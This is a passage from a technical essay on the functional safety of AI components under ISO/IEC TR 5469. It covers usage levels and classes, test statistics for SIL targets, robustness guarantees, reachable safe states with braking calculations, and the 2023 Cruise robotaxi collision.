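The argument for level D depends on the independent shutdown. If the forecast is wrong, the shutdown still acts at 4%, with the same sensors and logic as before. Flehmig and colleagues conclude that the AI adds no risk in terms of safety integrity, and they present the level as their own interpretation of TR 5469.

However, the purpose of the forecaster is to let operators act early and so avoid a shutdown. If it works, the shutdown has to act less often, and a change in the demand rate is the very example that TR 5469 gives for level C. The frequency of accidents depends on both numbers:

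frequency of hazardous events = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the shutdown matches Lundteigen's SIL 2 example, with one demand a year and a hazardous event about once in 200 years. If operators use the forecasts to avert half of the demands, the event occurs about once in 400 years. But if reassuring forecasts lead them to wait when they would otherwise have acted on a rising sensor reading, and the demands triple, the event occurs about once in 67 years. The shutdown is equally dependable in all three cases. With three demands a year, though, it would no longer be in low-demand mode, and engineers would have to assess it by its failures per hour.

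The forecast can also affect the shutdown through the manual trigger. An operator who would have pressed the button at 3% may hold off because the display predicts that the gas will level out. Flehmig and colleagues warn that a narrow uncertainty range can lead an operator to trust a forecast even when it is wrong. They want operators to act cautiously when the uncertainty is high, and to be trained to do so. This is sensible, but in recommending it they also admit that the forecasts influence what operators do.

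TR 5469 doesn't settle the matter. It describes a similar aid, a simulation that gives a human supervisor "what if" information about different decisions, and assigns it to "Usage Level C or D". It also warns that a human in the loop may not reduce the risk enough and may even increase it. Its example is a driver who doesn't notice black ice, doesn't understand why the autonomous car is going so slowly, and takes over.

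A case could even be made for level A2, which covers AI that makes no automated decisions inside a safety-relevant system, because Flehmig and colleagues describe the forecaster as part of the safety-related system, though not of the safety function. That wording is probably unintended, since their diagram separates the AI from the shutdown. The case for A2 would become serious if the plant's hazard analysis counted the operators' early response as one of the measures that make the risk tolerable, because the forecaster would then be supporting a measure on which safety depends.

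Level C is the better fit for the design the team describes. To justify level D, they would need two kinds of evidence. The first is technical and fairly easy to get. Engineers could crash the AI computer, flood its connection with data and feed it nonsense, then confirm that the shutdown system's sensors and response time don't change. A link that only carries data out of the shutdown system would help.

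The second kind concerns the operators. Crews could work through the same simulated leaks with and without the display, including large leaks for which the forecast is far too low. The team would compare how often the gas reaches the limit and how late the crews press the button. The trials should continue after the operators respond, because the leak estimate stays fixed even if they reduce the fuelling rate. The researchers also note that the model would have to be extended to cover active safety measures such as ventilation. If the display made no difference to the demand rate or the use of the button, level D would be justified, but the display would have failed at its purpose. A useful forecaster can hardly be at level D, unless one reads "no impact on the safety function" so narrowly that the demand rate doesn't count, and the example for level C is evidence against that reading.

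At level C the team would have to determine the AI's class and could not let the model learn in service. If the forecaster is in Class II, the team already has some of the evidence it would need. In tests of the second stage, for instance, the intervals that should contain 95% of the measured concentrations contained 99%, so they were cautious. But the team would find it much harder to defend the sparse data on large leaks.

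### Do the usage levels ignore the risk of the application?

In their article for KAN, Steimers and Bömer criticise the usage levels as well as the class criterion. They object that the draft treated AI inside a safety function as highly critical and AI used in development as less so, without considering the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A network that stops a robot from hitting people is at A1 whether the robot carries foam blocks or steel castings. The order of the levels can also be misleading, because a B1 code generator that puts a fault into the stop program of 10,000 robot arms may do more harm than an A1 network on a single slow machine.

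Other parts of the safety process deal with this risk. Before anyone assigns a usage level, engineers analyse the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and derive the SIL that the safety function must meet. TR 5469 states that the level of functional safety a system needs does not depend on whether it uses AI. The castings robot might need SIL 2 and the foam robot SIL 1 or none, regardless of what detects the people. The SIL then affects the work on the AI, because the "appropriate set of requirements" starts from the concepts of the existing standards, and teams plan verification according to the required level of safety. An annex on test data suggests how this could work. For modest requirements, the data should include some examples of each major risk factor. For stricter requirements, they should cover pairs of factors, such as a crouching person in dim light, and for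 the strictest, the team may need to cover combinations of three.

This answers most of the objection, but TR 5469 has no rule that links a SIL to an amount of evidence for AI. According to the table, an A1 network in Class II needs an appropriate set of requirements, and the wording is the same whether the function has to meet SIL 1 or SIL 3. The introduction also leads readers to expect an overview of the relative levels of functional-safety risk for the different combinations, which makes the misreading that Steimers and Bömer complain about more likely.

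### Hazards from components without a safety rating

The answer to Steimers and Bömer also depends on the hazard analysis identifying the risk. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chip company Qualcomm argue that in cars this analysis can miss risks from AI. They are concerned with components rated QM ("quality management"), for which the hazard analysis under ISO 26262 set no safety requirements. Some engineers take this rating to mean that the component can't cause a hazard.

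ISO 26262 has its own version of the SIL, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Exposure is how likely the situation is to arise, and a higher controllability number means that the people involved will find it harder to avoid the harm. In the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, the sum of the three numbers determines the rating. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

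One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while they continue to supervise the car. An AI perception system checks whether the car is on a suitable road. Suppose the car is on a similar road next to the motorway, but the system places it on the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something. The hazard analysis rates this S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, so the function is QM. The stated reason is that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe.

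ISO 21448, the automotive standard for performance limits, gives a different result for the same ratings. As Abbaspour and colleagues apply it in this case, the team has to assess the remaining risk, however rare the situation is, because severity and controllability are both above zero (each is rated 2). The researchers then assume that this risk exceeds the acceptable limit and derive requirements for the perception system, including at least three independent types of sensing and no more than one wrong classification of the road in ten hours.

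The case is an illustration not based on accident data, and the researchers offer the requirements as a proof of concept. At 100 kilometres per hour, one wrong classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The paper gives one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a target, so the rest of the car would have to prevent at least 999 of every 1,000 wrong classifications from ending in such an event.

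A defender of the existing standards could reply that a QM rating never meant "harmless", and that ISO 21448 already covers this hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues would largely agree, since they are criticising a misunderstanding among engineers and want teams to use the standards together. The QM rating in their case depends on one judgement, C2, which assumes that the driver can normally control the situation, even though the AI has just signalled that the driver can let go of the wheel. With C3 the total would be 7, and the function would be ASIL A. A team that accepted the QM rating would have no safety function to protect, and could easily place the perception system at usage level D under TR 5469.

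## What must a Class II component show?

A team with a Class II component must work out the "appropriate set of requirements" itself, and clause 7 of TR 5469 gives a method. The team divides the making and running of the AI model into three stages, lists the properties that matter at each stage, and works down from each property to something it can check.

### Three stages, with four steps in each

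TR 5469 takes the stages from ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI concepts and vocabulary, and calls the scheme the *three-stage realization principle*. On the robot arm with its person-detecting camera network, the stages are:

1. *Data acquisition.* The team collects photographs of the factory floor, and later the installed camera supplies live images.
2. *Knowledge induction from data and human knowledge.* The network learns from the photographs. People contribute too, for instance by deciding that a worker half hidden behind a pillar still counts as a person.
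3. *Processing and generation of outputs.* The trained network receives a new image and computes whether someone is there.

The stages make the team look at the data as well as the software. They are not a life cycle and don't replace the one in IEC 61508.

At each stage the team names a desirable property, breaks it into topics, finds methods and techniques for each topic, and derives acceptance criteria from the methods, with thresholds where possible. The team then uses the criteria in an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can present this argument as an assurance case, a document that ties each safety claim to its evidence.

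Annex B applies the method to the warehouse robot and its distance images. The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted divides the properties among the stages as follows.

| Property | Question for the robot | Data acquisition | Knowledge induction | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specifiability | What must the network do, and which images express that? | yes | yes | yes |
| Domain shift | What if the warehouse differs from the training environment? | – | yes | yes |
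| Verifiability | How does the team assess the network's performance? | – | yes | yes |
| Robustness | How well does it cope with disturbed inputs? | yes | – | yes |
| Interpretability | Can people understand the results? | – | yes | yes |
| Explainability | Do people understand the parts of the model and the reasons for its design? | – | yes | – |

The table was drafted a little carelessly. The annex calls the last property "transparency" in its list and "explainability" in its table, although clause 8 distinguishes the two terms. The gap for robustness is also odd, because clause 10 lists several ways to make a network more robust during training, which a team that copied the table would overlook.

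### One property through all three stages

Only specifiability covers all three stages of the robot example, but Annex B doesn't analyse it at each stage. The annex's two examples contain only two completed analyses, one of specifiability in the car's training stage and one of verifiability in the robot's output stage. The rest of the chain below is therefore an illustration built from the annex's questions.

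At the data stage, the topic is which scenes the cameras will encounter. The method is to write down the limits of the operating environment and compare the collected images with them. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, gives a real example from a system that inspects photographs of welds. Experts fixed a range of image brightness, a rotation of at most 30 degrees either way and a shift of at most 5 millimetres. For the warehouse, an acceptance criterion could be that the data include every permitted combination of aisle width and lighting.

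For the car, Annex B analyses the training stage under two topics. The first is the data set specification, which covers the amount and type of data and how the team divides the data between training and testing. The team measures coverage and distribution, and can select images by hand or by active learning, in which it uses the model to help pick the images most worth labelling. The second is the labelling policy. In the annex's example, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image pixel by pixel, and a third person repeats the work on a random 10% of the data.

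The output stage concerns what counts as a correct distance image. The robot's team can derive requirements for the network from the performance requirements in existing standards for safety sensors. It then compares the computed distances with measured ones. The annex's analysis of verifiability suggests performance measures for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the full data set. A network can score well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, it might get 99.9% of all pixels right but miss a forklift's thin forks in every image.

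Annex B contains almost no thresholds. It lists data-set coverage as a measure but doesn't state how much is enough, and it has two people label each image but doesn't state how often they may disagree. The team must set those numbers, which are the hardest part of the chain to justify.

### How far a guarantee of robustness reaches

Annex C grades robustness methods by how strict the requirements are. For modest requirements, it lists measures such as regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, and cross-validation, in which the team repeatedly trains on different subsets of the data and tests on the rest. For stricter requirements, the team adds adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. For the strictest, the annex lists formal methods and the *maximum safe radius*, the largest disturbance that provably leaves the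 result unchanged.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues define such a guarantee for an input x and a network f as a number c for which

‖δ‖ < c implies f(x + δ) = f(x)

where δ is the disturbance and ‖δ‖ its size. One way to obtain c is to build the network so that its output can't change too quickly. Suppose it computes a score s(x) and reports a person when the score is above zero. If the score never changes by more than K times the size of the disturbance, a score of m can't drop to zero until the disturbance reaches m/K. The guaranteed radius is therefore m/K.

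With a score of 0.6 and K = 2, the radius is 0.3. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.003 produces a disturbance of √10,000 × 0.003 = 0.3, which is the limit of the guarantee. A cloud passing over the factory's skylight would change the image by more than that, so the proof would not cover it, although the network may well still give the right output.

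The guarantee also holds only around the image it was computed for. A stable answer can still be wrong. For example, a network that never reports a person is perfectly robust, but it misses everyone.

### Verification problems and their remedies

Clause 9 covers verification and starts from the rule that "What is not in the data cannot be learned." Engineers can rarely explain a large network completely, so most of the clause is about judging it indirectly, by examining how it was built. The clause doesn't match its remedies to its problems one by one, so the pairings here are partly inferred.

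**No prior specification.** The remedy is to design the data from the hazard analysis. The team checks that

- every scenario in the hazard analysis has data, such as people crouching beside the arm;
- the test data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, such as different clothing and lighting;
- there are enough data for each situation, and they are diverse enough;
- the results stay stable across inputs that a person would put in the same group.

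These checks catch mistakes that a total count of images would hide. If every photograph of a crouching person shows the same worker in an orange vest, the network may have learned to detect the vest. But the checks begin with the hazard analysis, so they can't reveal a scenario that nobody thought of. TR 5469 recommends physical tests partly for this reason.

Engineers can't separate a neural network's behaviours as they can in ordinary software, where each hazard usually has its own countermeasure that can be tested alone. A network has no separate part for detecting crouching people. If the team adds thousands of images of them to the training data, training can shift all the weights, and the network may get worse at detecting people who carry plywood. Engineers can't undo this mixing, but they can keep a test set for each risk and rerun every set after each retraining. Dividing the network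 into modules also makes it easier to verify.

**Limited test coverage.** TR 5469 recommends simulation, which can produce rare and dangerous scenes with known correct answers. The team first has to use physical tests to show that the simulator is realistic enough for its purpose. Another remedy is metamorphic testing, which checks relations between results. For example, mirroring an image from left to right shouldn't make a detected person disappear, and a tester can check this without labelling the image. In back-to-back testing, engineers compare two versions of a system and investigate where their results differ. TR 5469 warns that this is likely to miss gaps in the training data if both versions were trained on data from the same source.

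**Unpredictable results.** A trained network is usually deterministic, yet its results can look random because nobody can foresee them. TR 5469 relies on a systematic verification process to address this and treats explainable AI as a future solution. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues caution that methods applied after training can give misleading explanations of a model's reasoning, for instance when SHAP, a popular method, divides credit between correlated inputs. For now, they trust only explanations from models simple enough to understand directly, such as decision trees. Heat maps that show which pixels influenced a result can still expose a fault, such as a network that responds to the floor markings instead of the worker.

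Clause 9.2 also mentions drift, in which conditions in service move away from the training data.

### How many tests without a failure are enough?

Testing can also yield a number. Suppose the team wants to show that the component fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which is the SIL 3 ceiling for a function in low-demand mode. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team chooses n so that a component exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

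0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The component therefore needs to handle 2,995 demands without a failure to reach 95% confidence. This does not mean that the component has a 95% probability of being safe.

The same reasoning gives the 30 million hours of testing for SIL 3 in continuous operation. With a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), and for a limit of 1 in 10 million per hour the calculation becomes

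T ≥ −ln 0.05 / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours

Passing the demand-based test would not show that the arm meets SIL 3, because the test measures the probability of failure per approach and the arm's SIL depends on failures per hour. The test looks far easier because a team can stage the demands. If someone walks up to the arm once a minute, 2,995 approaches take about 50 hours.

A component also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One that fails once in 10,000 demands is ten times better than required, but it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in the test. To have a 95% chance of passing, it must fail no more than about once in 58,000 demands. A team could plan a test that allows one failure, but that test would need about 4,740 demands.

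The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The demands are independent. Three thousand video frames of one person walking past are closer to one test than to 3,000.
- The demands represent real use. If the arm will meet people carrying plywood and the test contains none, the result doesn't apply to them.
- The team notices every failure. A wrong label can turn a missed person into an apparent success.
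- The component doesn't change. If the team finds a failure and retrains the network, the count for the new network starts at zero.

Rare events hardly appear in representative tests. TR 5469 suggests including dangerous rare events in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. The share of failed tests then no longer gives the failure probability in service. To estimate that probability, the team has to calculate the failure rate for each kind of event and weight it by how often that event occurs in service.

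An average failure probability can also hide who bears the risk. A probability of 1 in 1,000 could mean that the network misses each worker about once in 1,000 times, or that it misses one worker in 1,000 every time. The test result is the same in both cases, but in the second case that one worker has no protection.

### Can software have a failure probability?

Some safety engineers would reject the calculation for software, because its failures are systematic and there seems to be nothing random to measure.

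The randomness is in the inputs, so even a deterministic network can have a failure probability. If P(x) is the probability that a demand presents image x, the failure probability is the sum of P(x) over all the images on which the network fails. It therefore depends on the network's surroundings as well as the network itself. A night shift or a new uniform can change it even if the software stays the same, so a supplier can't quote it as a fixed property of the network.

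Braband and Schäbe, who want to count AI errors against the SIL's failure budget, show how they would divide that budget. A SIL 1 function in low-demand mode may fail in up to 0.1 of demands. They allot 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI, and then split the AI's share by

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

Here α is the probability of a dangerous misclassification, and γ covers the chance that a statistical estimate behind α is wrong. Only a quarter of the total budget is left for α. At SIL 4, where the total is 0.0001, the same split would allow the classifier one dangerous misclassification in 40,000 demands.

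This method is much stricter than the zero-failure test. If a team counted the test's remaining 5% doubt against the budget this way, the doubt alone would take up the AI's entire share at SIL 1. The method is very pessimistic because it treats every wrong estimate as a certain failure, but it shows how much the test's result depends on the choice of 95% confidence.

Braband and Schäbe don't think that failure-free operation is enough evidence on its own. They cite requirements of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, which are hard to accumulate, so they want an assessor to analyse the model itself, which the manufacturer must disclose. The formula above gives the same figure for the SIL 4 ceiling but only 300,000 hours for SIL 1. The paper doesn't explain why its SIL 1 figure is ten times higher.

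For a neural network, they appeal to a theorem that a single-layer network with enough nodes can approximate any continuous function. The theorem shows that a good network exists, but not that training has found it. In 2020, Braband and Schäbe knew of no published, complete safety argument for any AI application. They posed a seemingly simple problem as an open challenge: if points on a plane fall into two groups and the process that produced them is unknown, what checkable assumptions would allow a safety case for a classifier?

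TR 5469 cautiously supports the statistical view. It calls extending such assumptions to AI "relatively novel", and notes that statistics give a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper bound. IEC 61508-3 already includes probabilistic testing among its techniques, so the dispute is narrower than it sounds. Statistics can't replace the other evidence, though, because their assumptions about the data need evidence too.

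Current AI models are still far from meeting a SIL. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that the railway industry uses AI only where safety doesn't depend on it, and that models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy. Accuracy is measured per image and a SIL in failures per hour, so the comparison is rough. But at ten images a second, 99% accuracy means 360 wrong results an hour. Many would be harmless, and a system can combine several images before it acts. The component's developers would have to show that combining images removes nearly all the dangerous errors, even though errors tend to recur across neighbouring images.

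### A case study: how full is the battery?

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested a neural network that estimates the charge left in a car battery. Its inputs are far simpler than a camera image. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. The study follows ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, so it doesn't assign a TR 5469 class, but it provides the kind of evidence a Class II component needs.

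The network takes 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature and produces one estimate of the charge as a percentage. In the proposed design, a conventional monitor also checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. Skoglund and colleagues went through the sensor faults listed in ISO 26262 and assigned each countermeasure to the monitor or the network. The network still has some safety requirements of its own unless the monitor can handle every way the network might fail.

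They then tested robustness by *fault injection*, which means deliberately corrupting the inputs. The computer stores each reading as a 64-bit number, and they fixed one bit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. Testing both values for bits 3 to 64 of each of the three inputs gave 372 faults. For each fault, they compared the estimates with those from the uncorrupted readings.

Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. When a bit was stuck at 0, temperature readings changed the most but the resulting estimates changed the least. The size of an input error does not reliably predict its effect because the network gives its inputs different weights.

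Some faults also stayed hidden for much of the discharge. Fixing bit 11 of the voltage at 1 had no significant effect until the charge fell below about 44%, so a test that stopped at half charge would have missed it. The delay comes from the number format, in which bits 2 to 12 store a power of two. The software scales each reading to between 0 and 1. For a scaled value of 0.9, bit 11 is already 1, so the fault changes nothing. For 0.4, bit 11 should be 0, and the fault turns the value into 1.6.

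A simple check could catch that fault, since 1.6 is outside the permitted range. Faults that fix a high bit at 0 are harder to catch, because they can shrink a reading almost to zero, which is still within range. A very low voltage reading would suggest an empty battery, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

The study covers three links in TR 5469's chain, a property (robustness), a topic (stuck sensor values) and a method (fault injection), but it lacks an acceptance criterion. Skoglund and colleagues measured how far the estimates moved but did not set a limit beyond which the battery would be in danger. They also compared the corrupted estimates with the network's normal estimates instead of the battery's true charge. The training data came from only six discharge cycles at mixed loads, with no charging, although overcharging is the main hazard. The researchers expect the results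 to carry over to charging and note that a low estimate at the end of a discharge would affect the charging that follows. They have not yet evaluated the monitor. The experiment is useful for finding weaknesses, but it would support only a small part of a safety case.

### Who decides that the evidence is enough?

Annex B places both of its examples in Class II because the team can identify methods for the properties on its list. Neither example includes a test result. A component can therefore be in Class II before anyone has shown that it is safe.

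The team also chooses which properties to list. The car's list includes generalisation, diversity and confidence. The warehouse robot's list has none of these, although both systems use camera networks to avoid collisions, and Annex B doesn't explain the difference. A manufacturer has an incentive to leave out any property it can't satisfy, so an assessor would do well to look for missing properties before checking the evidence for the others.

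TR 5469 doesn't specify who decides whether the evidence is enough. Under IEC 61508, the manufacturer makes the case and an independent assessor judges it. TR 5469 does require the acceptance criteria to fit with general principles for acceptable risk. Those it lists include ALARP, under which the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, and GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system must be no worse overall than the one it replaces. These two can lead to different verdicts. For example, a camera network might match the old laser scanner and satisfy GAMAB, while ALARP could still require the team to keep the scanner too if that costs little. Neither principle sets how many images of crouching workers are enough, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same network.

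A component belongs in Class III when no known method could show the necessary risk reduction, however good the network might be. A failed test doesn't by itself put a component in that class. If the network misses three people in 2,995 approaches, the method works but the network isn't good enough, so the team can improve it and test again.

What a component must show depends on the SIL, and on this reading so does its class. Suppose that failure-free operation is the only convincing evidence for the arm's camera network. To show that the network meets the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the team needs about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 arms running day and night could accumulate in four months. For SIL 3, the same 100 arms would need 34 years. The same network could then be in Class II for a SIL 1 function and in Class III for a SIL 3 function.

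## When can a safe state be reached?

When the AI component that processes a robot arm's camera images misses a worker, the arm has to stop to reach its safe state. The component's error can prevent the arm from stopping, and switching the component off could increase the danger if no other sensor covers the floor.

### A state of the equipment

A 1997 draft of IEC 61508-4 defines a safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved. According to a note to the definition, the equipment may have to pass through "a number of intermediate safe states" before the final one, and in some situations a safe state exists only while the equipment is continuously controlled, for a short time or indefinitely. Both points apply to a chemical reactor whose contents produce heat. Closing the feed valve stops new material from entering, but the cooling has to keep running until the reaction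 dies down.

TR 5469 takes over the term "safe state" without defining it. The term is not among the 17 listed in the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. It appears in the definitions of a safety function and a safety-related system, but not in those of the three classes.

Some related standards apply the same definition of a safe state to different things. As quoted by Schneider Electric, IEC 61511-1, for the process industry, refers to the state of the process, and IEC 61800-5-2, for electric drives, refers to the state of the drive. A drive without torque may be in its safe state, but if it moves an arm that is holding a casting at head height and the joint has no brake, gravity will pull the arm down.

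ISO 26262, the automotive standard, defines a safe state as an operating mode of a vehicle system, in case of a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. This definition presupposes a failure, so it fits a broken steering sensor but not a network that works exactly as trained and still misses a pedestrian.

Automated driving has another term, the *minimal risk condition*, which comes from J3016, the document in which the engineering society SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a "stable stopped" condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash. The risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. For example, a car stopped on a level crossing is stable and stopped, though few people would call it safe. Safety is also outside J3016's stated scope.

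### Five conditions

A safe state is *reachable* if the equipment can get to it in time, without causing harm on the way, with whatever still works. TR 5469 has no such term, but the standards and the research on automated driving together suggest five conditions:

1. A safe state exists for this hazardous event.
2. Something detects the danger.
3. Detection, decision and action together take less time than the danger leaves.
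4. The parts needed for the action still work.
5. Neither the way to the safe state nor staying there causes harm.

**Existence.** A safe state must exist for the hazard in question. This follows from the IEC's definition of a safety function, which ties the safe state to a "specific hazardous event". Cutting all power to the arm protects a person within its reach, but it also makes the gripper drop the casting if the gripper needs power to hold on.

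**Detection.** *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang et al., 2018) models a vehicle as a set of states with transitions between them. If a critical error goes undetected, the vehicle enters a hazardous state with unknown consequences. It may crash, a later check may find the error, or the error may disappear by itself. Detection is often the hardest condition to meet for a neural network, because its output can look the same for a missed person as for an empty floor.

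**Time.** The limit is the *process safety time*, the time between a dangerous failure and the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. ISO 26262 has a similar quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval. The condition is

detection time + decision time + action time < process safety time

If a network misses someone without any part failing, the time available to reach a safe state has to be measured from when the person's approach creates a danger. Suppose a worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and enters the camera's view 0.8 metres from the arm's reach. This leaves half a second. Combining images makes errors rarer but takes time. A system that takes ten images a second and waits for three matching results may use 0.3 seconds, leaving the arm 0.2 seconds to stop.

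**Working parts.** Törngren and colleagues assume that a car's steering, brakes and power supply can tolerate most faults, though not a flat tyre. They also want to avoid common-cause failures, in which one event disables both the main system and its substitute. If the arm's camera and laser scanner share a power supply, for example, one blown fuse disables both.

A system can reach fewer safe states as its parts fail. Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi company, included its own scale of "degraded states" in a filing to California regulators.

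| State | What has gone wrong | What the car can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DS1 | a harmless hidden malfunction | finish the shift |
| DS2 | a tolerable malfunction in a safety system | finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| DS3 | a malfunction that puts its driving ability at risk | pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| DS4 | partial loss of the main driving system | slow gradually to a stop while steering out of places such as intersections |
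| DS5 | total loss of the main driving system | stop quickly in its lane |

At DS5 the car has to stop wherever it happens to be.

Reaching a safe state and staying in it should both be harmless. The IEC's note on intermediate states implies that the route matters. Törngren and colleagues give the example of a car that simply stops when it detects a critical error, which could be very risky in a tunnel or the left lane of a motorway.

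### The same idea in control theory

Control engineers can state most of this as a property of a set. Let x be the state of the equipment, such as its position and speed. Let S be the set of safe states and U the set of unsafe ones, for instance all states in which the robot touches a person while moving. A backup controller takes over at time 0. A disturbance d, such as a slippery floor or a person's movement, can vary within stated limits. The states from which the backup controller succeeds within time T are

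R(T) = { x(0) : for every allowed d there is a time t ≤ T such that x(t) is in S, and x(s) is not in U for any s from 0 to t }

The controller must also be able to keep the equipment in S afterwards. This corresponds to the IEC's remark about continuous control.

Four of the five conditions appear in the formula: S must not be empty, T limits the time, the controller may use only parts that still work, and the route must avoid U. The fifth, detection, is not included because the formula covers only the time after the backup controller takes over. If detection and switching take 0.3 seconds, the equipment must still be in R(T) when they finish, whatever the faulty AI component did in the meantime.

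Törngren and colleagues describe an established design, called Simplex, that uses such a set. Engineers calculate in advance the states from which a simple, well-tested controller can take over, and a monitor switches to that controller before the equipment leaves those states. On a road, engineers cannot determine the set at design time because it changes whenever another vehicle moves, so Törngren and colleagues have the car recalculate its limits as it drives.

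Such a guarantee covers only the disturbances the engineers allowed for. If they assumed that people would walk, the guarantee no longer applies when somebody runs.

### A robot 1.5 metres from a person

A warehouse robot drives at 2 metres per second towards a person who is standing still. Detection and switching take 0.3 seconds, and the robot then brakes at 2 m/s². With v for speed, τ for the delay and a for the deceleration, it needs

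vτ + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.3 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres

If the person is 1.5 metres away when the delay begins, the robot can no longer reach a safe state by stopping. It travels 0.6 metres before the brakes act, brakes over the remaining 0.9 metres, and hits the person at about 0.63 metres per second. Braking is still worthwhile because it removes about two thirds of the speed, but it doesn't prevent the hazardous event.

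The robot could have stopped within 1.5 metres from a speed of up to about 1.92 metres per second, so it was only 4% too fast. At 1 metre per second, it needs 0.55 metres to stop.

The disturbances can matter more than the speed. The next table keeps the robot at 2 metres per second.

| Situation | Distance needed |
| --- | --- |
| person standing still, dry floor | 1.60 m |
| the network needs another 0.3 seconds | 2.20 m |
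| a wet floor halves the braking | 2.60 m |
| the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | 3.68 m |
| wet floor and walking person | 6.28 m |

A team that allows for both a wet floor and a walking person needs almost four times the original distance. The team can drive the robot more slowly or use a sensor with a longer range.

Whether the robot can reach a safe state also depends on what the backup controller can do. In a wide aisle, a robot that is too close to a person to stop in time might still steer around them. The team can count on this only if the backup controller can steer and the space beside the person is free.

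A better detector helps here only if it responds sooner. When the robot is 1.5 metres away, moving at 2 metres per second, and the same delay has yet to pass, even a detector that never makes a mistake cannot prevent the collision.

### From a press to an aircraft

A factory press can have a *passive* safe state, one it can stay in without power or control. When a hand breaks the light beam, the controller cuts the power, and a spring-loaded brake stops the ram and holds it. A power failure has the same effect. For such a machine, the backup can be to do nothing, which Egawa and Mariani call a "fail-safe null action".

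Even then, standstill is not always safe. If the ram has already trapped a hand, keeping the ram still prolongs the injury, so the press needs a controlled way to release the hand. The 1997 draft of IEC 61508-4 describes "fail safe" as a concept that can be useful for fairly simple systems with well-defined failure modes, but does not adopt it because the standard also had to cover much more complex systems.

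An aircraft has no passive safe state until it has landed. If the engines stop, it can glide, but a pilot or an automatic system must control it continuously. In still air, an airliner that glides 15 metres forward for every metre of height it loses can reach a runway 150 kilometres away if it starts from 10 kilometres up, but only 15 kilometres away if it starts from 1 kilometre up.

A car lies between the two, because it can stand safely in a parking space without power but needs steering and brakes to get there. Törngren and colleagues note that a car can usually reach a minimal risk condition in much less time than the trip takes, so it can abandon the trip for safety. An airliner over an ocean may have to fly for hours before it can land.

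This difference affects how reliable the backup has to be. Suppose a backup controller fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If a car needs it for 10 seconds, the chance that it fails in that time is about 1 in 36 million. If an aircraft needs it for three hours, the chance is about 1 in 33,000, more than a thousand times higher. This helps explain why aircraft control systems have so much redundancy.

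The type of equipment also determines which errors are harmless. Under the IEC definition that Schneider Electric quotes, a *safe failure* is one that needlessly triggers the safety function and so puts the equipment into a safe state, or that makes this more likely. A false alarm on the press means some lost production, but one that stops a car in the fast lane of a motorway could cause a crash. Engineers could lower the threshold for the gripper's load detector without much worry, because treating an empty gripper as loaded only slowed the arm. Setting the threshold for a car's pedestrian detector is harder, because missed pedestrians and false alarms can both lead to injuries.

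### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A manoeuvre meant to reach a safe state can itself cause harm. In San Francisco, a driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped 1.8 seconds later with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, it began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped again 8.8 seconds after it first hit her.

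Cruise commissioned and published two reports, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reanalysed both and advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the most favourable light possible.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software's response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car had made contact. For this frontal impact, the correct response was an emergency stop. But the pedestrian was lying so low and so close that the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software calculated that she was beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact and began steering the car to the outermost lane to stop there.

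The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map kept the software from accepting that position. The car therefore set off to reach the outermost lane.

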